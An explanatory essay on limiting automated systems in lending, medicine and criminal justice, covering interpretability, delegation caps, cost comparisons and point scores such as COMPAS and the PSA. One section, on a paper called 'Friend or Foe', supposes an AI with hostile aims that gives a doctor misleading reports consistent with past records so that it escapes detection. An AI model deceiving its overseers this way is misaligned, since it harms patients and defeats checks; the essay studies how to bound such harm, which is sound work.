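# Choosing Simpler or More Restricted Automation for High-Stakes Decisions

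## What can be limited in an automated system

Lenders, courts, hospitals and stock exchanges use automated systems for decisions that can deprive people of money, liberty or health. Each institution chooses how capable to make its system and how far the system may act before a person steps in. A lender, for example, can score applicants with a one-page table of points for things like missed payments and existing debt, which a clerk could add up by hand. Or it can use a model that predicts defaults more accurately but that nobody can understand, including the people who built it.

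Credit-scoring models can be simple or complex. The American company FICO has trained its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and turns the sum into a probability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that FICO's own technical report cites interpretability as a motive. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, built a more complex credit score from more than 500 pieces of information about each borrower, using boosted trees, which sum the results of many small decision trees. The more complex model may well perform better, but a lender might still prefer a less capable system, or a capable one under tight restrictions, if people can more easily predict it, check it, stop it or undo what it did.

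### Capability and authority

Capability is how well a system performs its task and how wide a range of tasks it can perform. Delegated authority is the power to make or carry out a decision without a person approving each case. The two are easy to confuse because they often increase together, but an institution can reduce either one without reducing the other. Our lender could keep the unreadable model and only let it advise a loan officer, or it could let the crude scorecard approve small loans overnight, unsupervised.

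Organisations routinely require approval even for work that people are able to do, as when a junior engineer needs a signature before starting a job. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, apply this idea to AI agents there in *Separating Capability from Permission*. These agents are software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as running code, as well as to produce text. In their scheme, reviewers first rate what an agent can do on a five-step scale, and that rating limits how much independence it can have. They then choose its level of independence within that limit, based on the possible damage, whether people can reverse its actions and who is accountable for them. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, where a person starts every task, they send the agent back for redesign.

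*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives two examples of how an agent's autonomy can differ from its capability. An agent that scores well on every test has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

The authority given to a system also affects how much a flaw in its model matters. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine a security service whose object-recognition software wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. If a guard has to check the video before anyone acts, the guard sees that the man has no weapon, and the mistake does no harm. If the same software controls a weapon that selects and fires on targets by itself, the mistake kills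 him. A human check helps only if the person has time to make it. In high-frequency trading, where programs place orders in fractions of a second, no person is fast enough to intervene.

### Five kinds of restriction

An institution can restrict an automated system in at least five ways, all of them familiar from ordinary life.

- It can restrict the form of the model, and accept only calculations that a person can follow. A car park that posts its tariff at the entrance works this way, since any driver can work out the charge. The fare in a ride-hailing app usually gives the passenger no such chance.
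- It can restrict the size of each action, as a bank does with the daily limit at a cash machine. A hard limit is a bound that sits outside the decision system and that the operator cannot override. A soft limit is a warning that the operator can dismiss, like the box on a screen that asks "are you sure?". Brokers use both on trading orders, because a faulty program can run up large losses before anyone notices.
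- It can restrict the power to continue. A treadmill has a cord that clips to the runner's shirt; if the runner falls, the cord pulls out and the belt stops. The stock-market counterpart is the trading halt, or circuit breaker, an automatic pause in trading that a price move sets off.
- It can insist on the ability to undo. Deleted files go to a recycle bin first. A decision is reversible if people can undo it at acceptable cost, and the cost includes the effects on other people. Zheng and colleagues count a change that an agent makes to stored program code as reversible, because the old version is still there, but not a command that it sends to a chemical plant.
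- It can restrict the range of permitted tasks. A valet key starts the car and leaves the glovebox locked. For a driverless car or an AI agent the term is operating domain: the places, conditions and tasks in which the system may act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts "least privilege", the rule that an agent gets no more access than its task needs, first among its ten principles for managing agents.

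Restricting the form of the model can reduce its capability, because it rules out some models that might predict better. The other restrictions can leave the model unchanged and limit the effects its output can have. A lender worried about a bad model can therefore replace the model, cap the loans it may approve, or do both.

### Readable, opaque, auditable, predictable

People use these words loosely, and a good deal of the argument about automated decisions comes from treating them as one property.

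A readable model, called "interpretable" in the technical literature, is one whose whole calculation a person can follow. Under Lipton's strict test, a person should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every step in reasonable time. A model's type doesn't determine whether it passes. A formula with thousands of weighted factors fails, as does a rule list that runs for pages, and either may be harder to follow than a small neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees for this reason. It also includes a weaker property, decomposability, for models that are too large to work through whole but whose parts a person can inspect one at a time.

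An opaque model is one whose calculation is secret or too complicated for a person to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, treats COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, as opaque only because it is secret, since its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the owner published it. *How the machine thinks* adds a third source of opacity, the reader's lack of training. Publishing a model removes the secrecy, and teaching or a good expert witness makes up for the lack of training, but these remedies do little to help people follow a network with millions of connections.

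An auditable system leaves records from which an outsider can reconstruct and check a decision. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act covers part of this by requiring that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Logs may not be enough to check a decision, however. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an auditor who replays a suspicious trade by an AI agent and gets a different answer. The auditor cannot tell whether the cause is the random sampling built into language models, a new version of the model or a changed input.

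Predictability is how well someone can predict a system's performance in a given case. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates it with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding, and another as fog gets thicker. The performance of two more depends on a simple combination of both conditions, and the last two fail in patterns that are hard to find, if there are any. Passengers can use the first system well by keeping it off mountain roads, even if they don't know how it works, but they have no similar way to avoid failures with the last two.

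A system can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose the lender publishes a scorecard that assigns two points for each missed payment and one point for debts above half of income, and it refuses anyone who reaches four points. Anyone can read the scorecard, but a clerk can still misapply it by counting a payment that the bank itself lost. If the clerk throws away the worksheet, nobody can audit the decision, even though the rule is readable. An opaque model can still be perfectly consistent. A neural network that nobody alters and that has no random step returns the same score for the same file every time, while two tired loan officers may judge that file differently. Consistency is weaker than predictability, since a small change in the file might still move the score in a way nobody foresaw. Kroll, in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that people can always understand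 a software system at a higher level, through its design and purpose and through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. That is a fair point about oversight by regulators, but it is less helpful to an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused the loan.

### Explanations produced afterwards

A common response to an opaque model is to keep it and add an explanation. This usually means fitting a simpler model to approximate its outputs, then examining the simpler model.

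Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original model, the institution could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the person reading it doesn't know whether theirs is one of them. Even when the outputs agree, the reasons may differ. A model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history will give results that correlate with race, so an explanation could reproduce most of its predictions from race alone and report race as the reason, although the original never used it. Rudin also shows an image classifier for which the regions highlighted as evidence look much the same whether the proposed answer is a Siberian husky or a flute.

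A readable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation itself. However, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of an opaque system, and can improve the combined accuracy of doctors and software. Blattner and colleagues find that the usefulness of an explanation depends largely on its aim, and that a regulator worried about unequal treatment learns more from an explanation built around differences between groups than from one that summarises the model's average behaviour. A rough summary may be good enough for a doctor who can weigh it against other evidence, but it could lead a refused borrower to spend a year fixing the wrong thing.

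### Accuracy, and the way errors fall

Comparisons between readable and opaque models often use AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random case where the event being predicted happened above a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Say four people took loans. Two defaulted, and the model had given them risk scores of 80 and 40. Two repaid, with scores of 50 and 20. Pairing each defaulter with each repayer gives four pairs. The defaulter with 80 scored higher than both repayers, and the defaulter with 40 scored higher than the repayer with 20 but not the one with 50. The defaulter has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

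AUC depends only on the order of a model's scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, so it can't show whether a stated risk of 20% means one default in five. AUC is also an average, and Lipton warns that such measures offer little assurance that a model behaves acceptably. In particular, they don't show how the errors are distributed.

COMPAS uses more than 130 items of information, and Rudin observes that if typists get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 73%, compared with about 5% for a five-item table. These errors do real harm, but they affect people individually and in different directions.

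A systematic failure is one fault repeated across many decisions until someone notices and stops it. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality readings from BreezoMeter, whose proprietary model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activity while several other models rated it dangerous and residents found ash on their cars. Everyone who looked up the affected areas got the same bad advice. Speed makes such failures worse, because a clerk who misunderstands a rule and handles twenty files a day takes a working week to make a hundred bad decisions, while a program with the same fault that handles twenty files a second takes five seconds. Readable models can also fail this way, since a wrong number in a published formula affects everyone it is applied to, but outsiders have a better chance of spotting the error.

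Test scores may not show that a model relies on a shortcut. Rudin cites Zech and colleagues, who noticed that their network for reading chest X-rays was picking up the word "portable" on the image, a label for the type of machine. A network that relies on such a label can seem accurate until a hospital buys different machines.

### The argument over readable models

Rudin argues that institutions should use readable models for high-stakes decisions, and that they would usually lose little or no accuracy by doing so. Her case is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as age, income or past arrests, where she finds that simple and complicated methods usually perform about equally well. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained much more by reading the models and correcting the data.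 Her theoretical reason, which she offers as a conjecture about what happens in practice, is that a finite dataset usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy. The larger this group, which she calls the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to contain a readable model. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) develops this idea by linking noisy data to the existence of simple models that perform as well as opaque ones. Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that companies earn more from secret ones, so she suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable one performs equally well. A weaker rule would require sellers of opaque models to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

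The case against simpler models is that lower accuracy can harm people. If a readable screening model catches 90 tumours in a hundred and an opaque one catches 93, choosing the readable model means missing three more. *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes the philosopher Alex London, who says any preference for less accurate models "carries risks to patient health and welfare", and cites a citizens' jury whose members were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than elsewhere. Simpler models are not automatically fairer either. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove that when one group is at a disadvantage, any scoring rule that simplifies by grouping different applicants together can be replaced by a more complex rule that is both more accurate and more equitable. For example, a college that stops reading essays removes the one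 place where a gifted student from a poor school could stand out. The proof doesn't show that a college or a bank will find the better rule, or that outsiders could confirm they had. Blattner and colleagues conclude that forcing lenders to use fully transparent models is inefficient unless the lender's interests differ greatly from the regulator's or the simple model gives up little accuracy. Rudin thinks simple models usually give up very little, and *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) treats the question of which choice leads to worse outcomes as an empirical one that nobody can settle in advance.

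## When a less capable system is the better choice

An institution that has to choose between a simple system and a more capable one can begin by adding up what each would cost in a typical year. Any system makes ordinary errors on individual cases, and once in a while it may also suffer a systematic failure. For a system that makes many similar decisions, the sum is:

*yearly loss = decisions × error rate × cost per error + chance of systematic failure × loss before someone stops it*

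The figures in this example are made up. Our lender decides on 100,000 applications for small loans a year, and each wrong decision costs it $200. The simple scorecard gets 6% of them wrong, and a more capable model gets 5% wrong. Each has a 2% chance per year of a systematic failure. Such a failure costs $3 million with the scorecard, because staff can read the table and soon find the mistake. With the more capable model, it goes unnoticed for longer and costs $30 million.

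| Expected yearly cost | Simple system | Capable system | Capable system, failure capped at $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | $1,200,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Systematic failure | $60,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $1,260,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,100,000 |

The simple system costs $200,000 more in ordinary errors but saves $540,000 on systematic failures, so the lender is better off with it. In the last column, the lender keeps the capable model and limits the damage, for example with a hard limit on the model's weekly lending. The simple system then saves only $40,000 on failures, less than its extra errors cost, so the capable system is the better choice. The two systems break even when a failure of the capable model would lose $13 million, because 2% of $13 million is $260,000, which is $200,000 more than the simple system's $60,000.

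The better choice also depends on what an error costs. The capable model makes 1,000 fewer errors a year, so it would be the better choice even without a cap if each error cost more than $540. A wrong decision on a small loan may well cost less than that, but a missed tumour costs far more. The cap also costs money because it will sometimes block good loans, and the capable model remains the better choice only if that cost is less than $160,000 a year.

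The formula omits the value of waiting for more information before a decision that is hard to undo. It also gives a 2% chance of losing $30 million the same weight as a certain bill of $600,000. A large bank might consider the two equal, but a $30 million loss would bankrupt a lender with $20 million in capital, so that lender has reason to avoid the risk even at a higher average cost.

### Measuring the inputs

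The lender can estimate the error rates by running both systems on old applications. If each system processed 10,000 applications and their error rates differed by one percentage point, the margin of error on that difference would be about 0.6 points either way, so the lender could be fairly sure which system was more accurate on those files. The lender's accounts show the average loss on a bad loan. The cost of refusing a good borrower is harder to find, because much of it falls on the borrower and never appears in the lender's books.

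Any estimate of the chance of a systematic failure is close to a guess. In the illustration, the capable model would be the better choice without a cap if its yearly chance of failure were below about 0.87% instead of 2%. The lender could hardly distinguish those two rates from experience, because a model with a 2% chance would get through ten years without a failure 82% of the time, and a model with a 0.87% chance would do so 92% of the time. To be 95% confident that the chance was below 0.87%, the lender would need about 345 years without a failure.

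The loss from a fault depends on how fast the money goes out and how long the fault lasts. If the faulty model loses $100,000 a day, it would have to run for 300 days to lose $30 million, and the break-even is 130 days. The lender can test its staff by planting a fault in a copy of the system and timing how long they take to find it, although real faults may be harder to spot. If it works, a hard limit like those brokers put on trading orders makes estimating that time less important, because the lender sets the maximum loss itself.

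### How long an accuracy advantage lasts

An error rate measured on old applications may not hold for new ones. Hand (2006) argues in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that the extra accuracy of complicated models often disappears in practice. A simple model already picks up the largest patterns in the data, so a complicated model can add only smaller ones, which are less likely to last.

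To show how much a simple model can do, Hand took ten datasets at random and compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that adds up weighted factors, with the best published result he could find for each. He measured how much each method reduced the error rate compared with always guessing the most common outcome. The simple method achieved 85% to 100% of the best method's reduction. On one dataset, guessing was wrong 35% of the time, the simple method 22% and the best method 20%.

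This measure can hide large differences. On another dataset, the simple method achieved 91% of the possible improvement but made nearly six times as many errors as the best method (8.3% against 1.4%). Hand acknowledges this but replies that small differences in error rate may vanish once conditions change. For our lender, though, a gap of that size would mean 6,900 more wrong decisions a year and cost $1.38 million, far more than the simple system saves on failures.

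Hand's evidence that the advantage fades comes from a large British bank's records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans between 1993 and 1997, with 17 facts about each. He fitted a linear rule and a more complicated decision tree to every second customer among the first 5,000. He then tested both on the customers in between, and on every second customer after that up to the 60,000th. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. A bank can't be sure who will repay a two-year loan until the two years are over. By then this bank was considering roughly its 40,000th customer, so if it had waited for complete results, it would have started using the tree just as the advantage was fading.

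This could change the result of the cost comparison. If the accuracy gap shrank from one percentage point to 0.2, the capable model would save only $40,000 a year on ordinary errors. With failures capped at $5 million, the simple system would save the same amount on failures, so the two would tie.

The bank data cover only one lender, one linear rule and one tree. Several statisticians replied to Hand. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected many more examples of complex models failing, given Hand's long experience with credit data. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, points out that a new method can be an important advance even if people oversell it. In his *Rejoinder*, Hand agrees that there have been substantial advances. He accepts Friedman's example of software that reads zip codes, where he imagines that conditions change little; borrowers' behaviour changes more than handwritten digits do.

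A lender can check how much this matters in its own business by building both models on loans from earlier years, testing them on later years and seeing whether the gap narrows. A random split of one year's loans can't show this. Even a test over time leaves out the applicants whom the lender refused, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. The lender may also change what it counts as a default, say from three months behind on payments to four. Uncertainty about the cost of each kind of error is easier to deal with. *Elaboration on Two Points* (Holte, 2006) describes a way to compare models when those costs are unknown. If one model is cheaper across the whole plausible range of costs, the lender doesn't need the exact figure.

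### Letting an agent choose, up to a limit

The cap in the cost comparison limits the damage from a fault. Economists have also worked out how tight a limit should be when the decision-maker is well informed but wants something different from its employer. The standard model goes back to Bengt Holmström in 1977. A principal (the employer) needs a number, such as a borrower's credit limit, but doesn't know the right value. An agent knows it but prefers a higher one. The principal can't use payments to change what the agent wants, and can only decide in advance which numbers the agent may choose.

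In the simplest version, the right number, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent always wants θ + b, where b is its bias. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the agent's choice and θ, so large misses count much more than small ones. Suppose 1 stands for a credit limit of $10,000 and the bias is 0.2, perhaps because the system's maker trained it to increase lending. A borrower who should get $3,000 then gets $5,000.

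If the lender sets no cap, every credit limit is $2,000 (0.2) too high and the average loss is 0.2², or 0.040. If the lender doesn't use the system at all, the best it can do is give everyone $5,000, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. So the biased system is better than no system, but adding a cap of $8,000 is better still. Borrowers who should get less than $6,000 still get $2,000 too much, and everyone else gets exactly $8,000. Someone who should have $7,000 gets $1,000 too much instead of $2,000, and someone who should have $10,000 gets $2,000 too little. Nobody's credit limit is further from the right figure than without the cap, and many are closer.

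| Rule, with a bias of 0.2 | Average loss |
|---|---|
| No delegation: $5,000 for everyone | 0.083 |
| System with no cap | 0.040 |
| Cap at $9,000 | 0.031 |
| Cap at $8,000 | 0.029 |
| Cap at $7,000 | 0.032 |
| Cap at $6,000 | 0.040 |
| Cap at $5,000 | 0.056 |

The best cap is 1 − b. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the general condition that the cap should be the number the principal would pick if it knew only that the agent had reached the cap. When b is 0.2, the cap is 0.8. The agent reaches it whenever θ is at least 0.6, and the average of the numbers from 0.6 to 1 is 0.8. The loss is b² in the share 1 − 2b of cases where the agent stays below the cap. The cases at the cap add 2b³/3, so the average loss is b² − 4b³/3, or about 0.029 here. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, proved that no other set of permitted numbers does better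 in this case, as *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) recounts.

A cap $1,000 above or below the best value still provides most of the benefit, so the lender needs only a rough estimate of the bias. But a cap below $6,000 is worse than no cap. Caps can also make it worth using a system that is too biased to use without one. With a bias of 0.4, an uncapped system has a loss of 0.16, almost twice the loss with no system, but the best cap reduces this to 0.075, slightly less than with no system. Once the bias reaches 0.5, no cap helps and the principal should decide alone.

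These results assume that the agent knows the right number and always leans the same way by the same amount. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) study a more general version and find that a simple range of permitted choices is still best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. In other cases, the best rule may forbid choices in the middle. Anesi and Seidmann show that this can happen when only a few situations are possible. In their example, a jury unsure about a murder charge might compromise by convicting on a lesser one. The judge tells the jurors that they can't do this unless they agree that the defendant committed the lesser offence. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that a single cap for all agents is still best when the principal doesn't know the agent's bias, as long as the principal dislikes bad outcomes strongly enough.

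A real lender can estimate the bias only if it eventually learns what the right credit limit was. It may learn this about borrowers who default, but not about those who could have managed a larger loan. A software fault also may not bias limits consistently in one direction. The cap prevents a faulty program from giving anyone more than $8,000, but the program could still deny everyone credit.

### When the system's aims are unknown

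*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a more worrying case, in which an AI either shares the principal's aims or has opposite ones, and the principal can't tell which. The paper's example is a risky medical treatment that works for 40% of patients. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, treating one who doesn't scores −1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. Without further information, the best choice is to treat nobody.

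Now suppose the doctor lets an AI use one more fact about each patient, which divides them into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this honestly, and the average score is 0.4. At worst, the AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the doctor's records. The doctor then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and the average score is −0.6. A doctor who considered only these two outcomes would have to be more than 60% sure of the better one before using the AI.

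Checking the AI against past data therefore doesn't always catch a lie, but the doctor can limit how many patients a lie affects. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI learns only a fact that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause wrong treatment for at most 1%. The same limit means an honest AI can do little good. When fewer than a third of a group need treatment, or more than two-thirds do, Fudenberg and Liang find that wider access improves the best case and worsens the worst case at a constant rate. A doctor who weighs the two cases by their probability should therefore give the AI full access or none. Partial access makes more sense for a doctor who wants some benefit but couldn't accept the worst case under full access.

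The doctor can measure and control the share of patients that the AI affects, but has to guess the chance that the AI is hostile. A system with imperfect aims may still be worth using. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that a capable agent with somewhat different values can have a higher expected value than a perfectly aligned agent with limited reach. However, handing over every possible decision would require near-perfect alignment.

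### Requiring a fully transparent model

Regulators can also limit what kind of model a lender uses. Blattner and colleagues compare two policies. In the first, the regulator allows only simple models with a few variables, which it can read in full. In the second, it allows any model and checks a short summary of it, which it gets by fitting a linear regression on a few variables to the model's scores. The regulator fixes the weights in the summary, and the lender chooses everything else.

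The better policy depends on what the two sides disagree about. Suppose they disagree only about home-equity credit lines, which are loans secured by the borrower's home. Having one might be a good sign in normal times but a bad sign in a downturn, which the regulator cares more about. A summary that includes this variable can settle the dispute, while a simple model would discard much of the other information that predicts repayment. If they disagreed about hundreds of variables, a short summary would miss most of the disagreement, and the simple model might be better.

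Blattner and colleagues prove an exact version of this. They compare two predictions, each as accurate as possible. The first uses the variables in the summary to predict the difference between the lender's ideal scores and the regulator's. The second uses the variables in the simple model to predict the regulator's ideal scores. The regulator should allow complex models if the first prediction has a smaller average squared error. The proof assumes that both sides measure their losses by squared error and that the regulator already knows the patterns in the data. It doesn't cover systematic failures that neither side expects.

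The study tested the two policies on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a card in 2012. In the first test, the regulator wanted similar scores for minority and other applicants. The complex model used boosted trees, and the simple one was a linear regression on five variables.

| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
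| Simple | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, with a general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a summary aimed at group differences | less than 0.1 | 0.1031 |

The simple model was less accurate than either of the complex models with a summary, and left a larger gap between the groups. The results of the second test were less clear. The regulator cared about a downturn, which Blattner and colleagues simulated by assuming that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default. For good times, they assumed that the same applicants would all repay. In the downturn, the complex model with a targeted summary had an error of 0.156, against 0.196 for the simple model the lender would have chosen. In good times, it did worse than that simple model, with an error of 0.125 against 0.104.

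These results don't answer Hand's objection, because the cards used to build the models and those used to test them date from the same year. A readable model better than a five-variable regression might also lose less accuracy. A regulator with similar data can measure how much a transparency rule reduces accuracy. The choice of summary also depends on how the lender's aims differ from the regulator's, which is harder to know.

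### People who rely on the machine

A more capable system can make the people around it less careful. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that uses both a human and an AI to choose a project. The human is more likely to find out which projects are good by working harder, but would rather avoid the effort. The AI finds out with a fixed probability and needs no effort. When the AI succeeds, it picks the best project for the organisation, while a human who succeeds picks a personal favourite that is worth somewhat less to the organisation. If the AI has the final say, the human's work matters only when the AI fails, so the human works less as the AI gets better.

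In one worked example, the human's chance of success equals the AI's chance of failure, and the human's choice is worth 80% as much as the best project. With no AI, the human works as hard as possible and always succeeds, so the organisation gets 0.8. With an AI that succeeds 37.5% of the time, the human succeeds 62.5% of the time, and the organisation gets 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.625 × 0.8, or about 0.69. The AI has to succeed 75% of the time before the organisation gets back to 0.8. A mediocre AI can therefore be worse than none, and an organisation might choose a less reliable AI to keep its staff working.

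This doesn't happen if the human's interests are far enough from the organisation's, or if the human's effort hardly responds to the AI's quality. When effort responds strongly, Athey and colleagues find that an organisation might even want an "antagonistic" AI, which recommends projects the human dislikes so that the human works harder to avoid them.

The argument is entirely theoretical. In the basic version, the AI either finds the best project or finds nothing, but a real system can give a wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty. Such errors make human checks more valuable and careless staff a bigger problem. The argument is also about reliability, and a simple system isn't necessarily less reliable. People may also stop checking a readable scorecard if it is right 94% of the time.

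An organisation can measure how reliable its AI is and use experiments to measure how much human effort falls. It is harder to find out how closely the staff's aims match the organisation's, especially if people have reasons to hide the difference. Athey and colleagues leave out pay and other incentives, which might keep up staff effort without making the AI worse. For example, an organisation could plant known errors among the AI's recommendations and reward staff for catching them.

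## Point scores and rule lists in criminal justice

When police in the United States arrest someone, a judge usually decides whether that person goes home or stays in jail until the trial. The judge has to guess whether the person would miss a court date or commit another crime in the meantime. A pretrial score estimates those chances from facts such as age and past convictions. Parole boards use similar scores when deciding whether to release a prisoner early, and some judges look at them before sentencing. A judge or parole board makes the final decision, but a high score can still help to keep someone locked up.

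Point scores in criminal justice date back to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each favourable fact about them and rated those with at least ten points unlikely to break parole. According to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), he was right about 86% of the people he rated unlikely to break parole and 51% of those he rated likely to. According to *Compounding Injustice* (2020), his facts included the national origin of the prisoner's father. Its inclusion is troubling, but anyone who read the list could see it and object.

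### Building a point score

Burgess chose his factors by hand and gave them equal weight. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, present a method called RiskSLIM that lets a computer choose both the factors and the points. It searches for the table that makes this sum as small as possible on past cases:

*average logistic loss + C₀ × number of factors used*

The logistic loss penalizes giving a low probability to what actually happened. If a table gave someone an 80% chance of reoffending and he did reoffend, the penalty is −ln(0.8), or about 0.22. If he didn't, the penalty is −ln(0.2), or about 1.61, because the table gave the true outcome only a 20% chance. C₀ is a further penalty for each factor in the table. If it is 0.01, a factor is worth adding only if it reduces the average loss by more than 0.01. The points must also be small whole numbers, for example between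 −5 and 5, so that people can add them up in their heads.

A common shortcut, fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding the weights, can go badly wrong. If three factors each have a weight of 0.4, rounding turns them all into zero, although together they more than triple a person's odds of reoffending. RiskSLIM instead searches among the whole-number tables and can prove how close its answer is to the best one. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 cases and 20 factors, it found a good table in 9 minutes and the best one in just under four hours. If the best table is too inaccurate, the institution knows from the proof that the cause is its own restrictions and not a poor search.

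*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) uses RiskSLIM to build a table for Broward County, Florida, that estimates the chance of a new charge within two years.

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or younger at the current charge | 1 |
| Four or more earlier misdemeanour (minor) charges | 1 |
| Any charge in the last three years | 1 |

The risk is 1 / (1 + e^(2 − total)), or 12% for a total of 0, 27% for 1, 50% for 2 and 73% for 3.

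Tom, an invented defendant, is 26 and under arrest for shoplifting. He has two earlier convictions for minor theft, the latest eighteen months ago, and he missed a court date in that case. He has never been to jail. Tom gets one point for his age and one for the recent charge, so his estimated risk is 50%. His lawyer can see at once that with the same record at age 32, his estimated risk would have been 27%.

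By contrast, the table that Wang and colleagues built for Kentucky ignores age and gives one point each for reaching two, three and five past arrests. Tom gets one point, which corresponds to a risk of 27%. The difference is partly because the Kentucky table predicts only new charges that end in conviction.

### Building a rule list

A rule list is another kind of readable model. The user starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, published this one, which predicts whether someone in Broward County will reoffend within two years:

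1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

None of the first three rules fits Tom, so the prediction is no.

Their program, CORELS, looks for the rule list with the lowest sum of its error rate on past cases and a penalty for length. There are too many possible lists to try each one, so it eliminates large groups at once. Suppose the first rule of a list gets 300 of 1,000 cases wrong. Later rules can't correct those errors, because the user stops at the first rule that applies. If the program has found a complete list with 280 errors, it can discard every list that starts with the 300-error rule. CORELS generally found the best list in seconds and proved it was the best within about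 ten minutes. "Best" here means best on the training data, among lists made from the conditions that the programmers supplied.

The published list was about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial score that Broward County uses, and matched random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. But it has odd gaps. It gives a yes to a 19-year-old man with a clean record and a no to a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences, because the second rule starts at age 21. A court could see this by reading the list's four lines, and might well refuse to use it. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists only make predictions and do not account for the consequences of jailing someone or letting them go.

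### COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment

Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS in the late 1990s. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that it was meant to help officials plan and manage the cases of people already in the correctional system, not to help judges choose sentences. It now scores four risks: reoffending in general, violent reoffending, failing to appear in court and breaking the terms of supervision. The general and violent scores run from 1 to 10 and are based on information including education, work and drug use. Equivant publishes guidelines but not the formulas.

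The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is free and public. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, created it from about 1.5 million cases in roughly 300 American jurisdictions. By 2020, courts in New Jersey, Arizona, Kentucky, Chicago and Houston were among its users. It has separate scores for missing court, for any new crime and for new violent crime, and between them they use nine facts. These are the points for any new crime:

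| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 |
| Any earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Any earlier felony (serious) conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Any earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 |

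A second table converts the total, which can reach 13, to a final score from 1 to 6. Tom gets one point for his earlier convictions and one for the missed court date. His total of 2 converts to a final score of 2. If he also had a pending charge, his total would be 5 and his final score 4.

### Contesting a secret score

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a COMPAS report that rated him high risk. Loomis could check the facts that went into the score, but not how the program used them, because the formula was secret. He argued that this violated his right to due process, since he couldn't test whether the formula was scientifically sound. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. It allowed judges to consider the score as long as it didn't determine the sentence, and it required a written warning about the tool's limits.

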